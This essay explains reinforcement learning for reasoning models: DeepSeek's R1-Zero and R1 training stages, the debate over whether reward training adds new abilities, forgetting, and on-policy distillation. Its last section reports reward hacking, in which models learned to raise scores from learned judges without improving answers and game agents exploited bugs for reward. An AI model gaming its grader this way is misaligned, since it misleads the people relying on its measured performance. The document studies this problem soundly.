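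R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, but R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a large amount of written reasoning and that some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce some good answers before training with reward began. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer to reinforce.

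R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weaker at writing and at general questions, for which it had received no reward. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then trained it with rewards for correctness and for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model again on a broader collection of examples, and finished with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

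| Stage | AIME | Chinese mathematics competition | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after first examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after first rewards | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after second examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

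The first examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but worse at reasoning. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Even so, training on these few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, more than two-thirds of the gain R1-Zero made from millions of attempts.

The finished R1 slightly outperformed R1-Zero on AIME but scored lower on the Chinese competition and the science questions. These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style examples restrict a model, but they do not prove it, because the two models also trained for different lengths of time on different questions. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test. A clean test would give both models the same rewards and amount of practice, and vary only the first examples.

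### New solutions or better odds on old ones

R1-Zero's higher scores could mean that it had learned new ways to solve problems, or that it had become more likely to use ones it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

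Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models outperformed their base models when given one attempt but did worse when given many. This held across several model families, reinforcement methods, and tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models gave. They concluded that reward training had mostly sharpened existing abilities. Copying a stronger teacher's solutions, by contrast, could add new ones.

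Such narrowing is not unique to reward, since Dang and colleagues also observed it in ordinary fine-tuning.

A base model given many attempts can also get answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Hou and colleagues summarise three later responses to Yue's argument. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the final number were right, and found that reward training extended what a model could do. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues found that much longer reward training uncovered strategies that the base model could not reach. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues found that reward-trained models could combine familiar skills in new ways but remained weak on problems that needed a fundamentally different approach.

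The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as new. If training raises a model's chance of writing a certain proof from one in a billion to one in two, the proof was formally within the model's range before training, but nobody would have found it by sampling. Yue's results show that the reward-trained models of early 2025 had gained little at the edge of their abilities, but the results don't set a limit for longer training or for harder problems.

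### Why reward training forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much of their earlier abilities models lose when they learn a new task through fine-tuning or through reward training. According to the summary by Lin and colleagues, fine-tuning caused more forgetting and moved the model's outputs further from the base model's. They attribute this to the fact that a reward-trained model learns from its own answers, so it tends to stay close to what it already does.

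A base model might solve a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fail the other 30%. The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. This is log(1/0.6), or 0.51, for a model that always uses A, and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for one that always uses B, though both always solve the problem. Reward training will usually end near A, because the model tries A more often, but a teacher who demonstrates only B trains the model to always use B.

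This could also explain why Hou's model learned more from the reward-trained model's solutions than from a stronger teacher's, since the reward-trained model came from the same base model and wrote in a similar way. However, distance from the base model is not the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

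### A teacher who scores the student's own answers

On-policy distillation combines a teacher with practice. The student model writes an answer by itself, and a stronger model then scores every token in it. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes how likely it would have been to choose each token, given everything the student had written up to that point. A common score for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

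If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.47. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.30. Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the student becomes more like the teacher in the situations that the student's own writing leads to.

As in DAgger, the student gets advice on how to continue from its own partial and possibly mistaken solutions, which a teacher's polished examples would never contain. It also gets far more feedback than a single score for the result would provide. An answer of 1,000 tokens receives 1,000 scores, which can show where the reasoning went wrong.

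Kevin Lu and the company Thinking Machines Lab described the method in 2025. Hou and colleagues report that it reduces the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning causes and needs less data and computation than reinforcement learning. In newer versions, one model acts as both teacher and student. The basic method is limited because its scores measure agreement with the teacher, not success. If the teacher scores a wrong step above a correct one, the student becomes more likely to take the wrong step, whereas a program that checks the answer would penalise the result.

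### Learning to game the grading

A checking program protects against a teacher's mistakes only if it measures the right thing. Agents in Minecraft and other 3D worlds exploited bugs to collect rewards, and a language model can similarly exploit whatever grades its answers. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check mathematics and code because its researchers had found that models learned to exploit neural networks used as judges. No such rules exist for helpful writing, so R1's last stage used learned judges, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. With more steps, the model began to raise its scores from these judges without improving its answers.

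*DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up learning from reward alone as an open challenge for complex tasks that no reliable judge can grade. For such tasks, the researchers also used training examples prepared by people.

Training on worked examples doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Ren, Lin and their colleagues used programs to select solutions with correct answers, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning could enter their data just as it could earn a reward. But a fixed set of examples contains such a solution only as often as the teacher wrote it, whereas in reward training every success makes the faulty method more likely on the next attempt.
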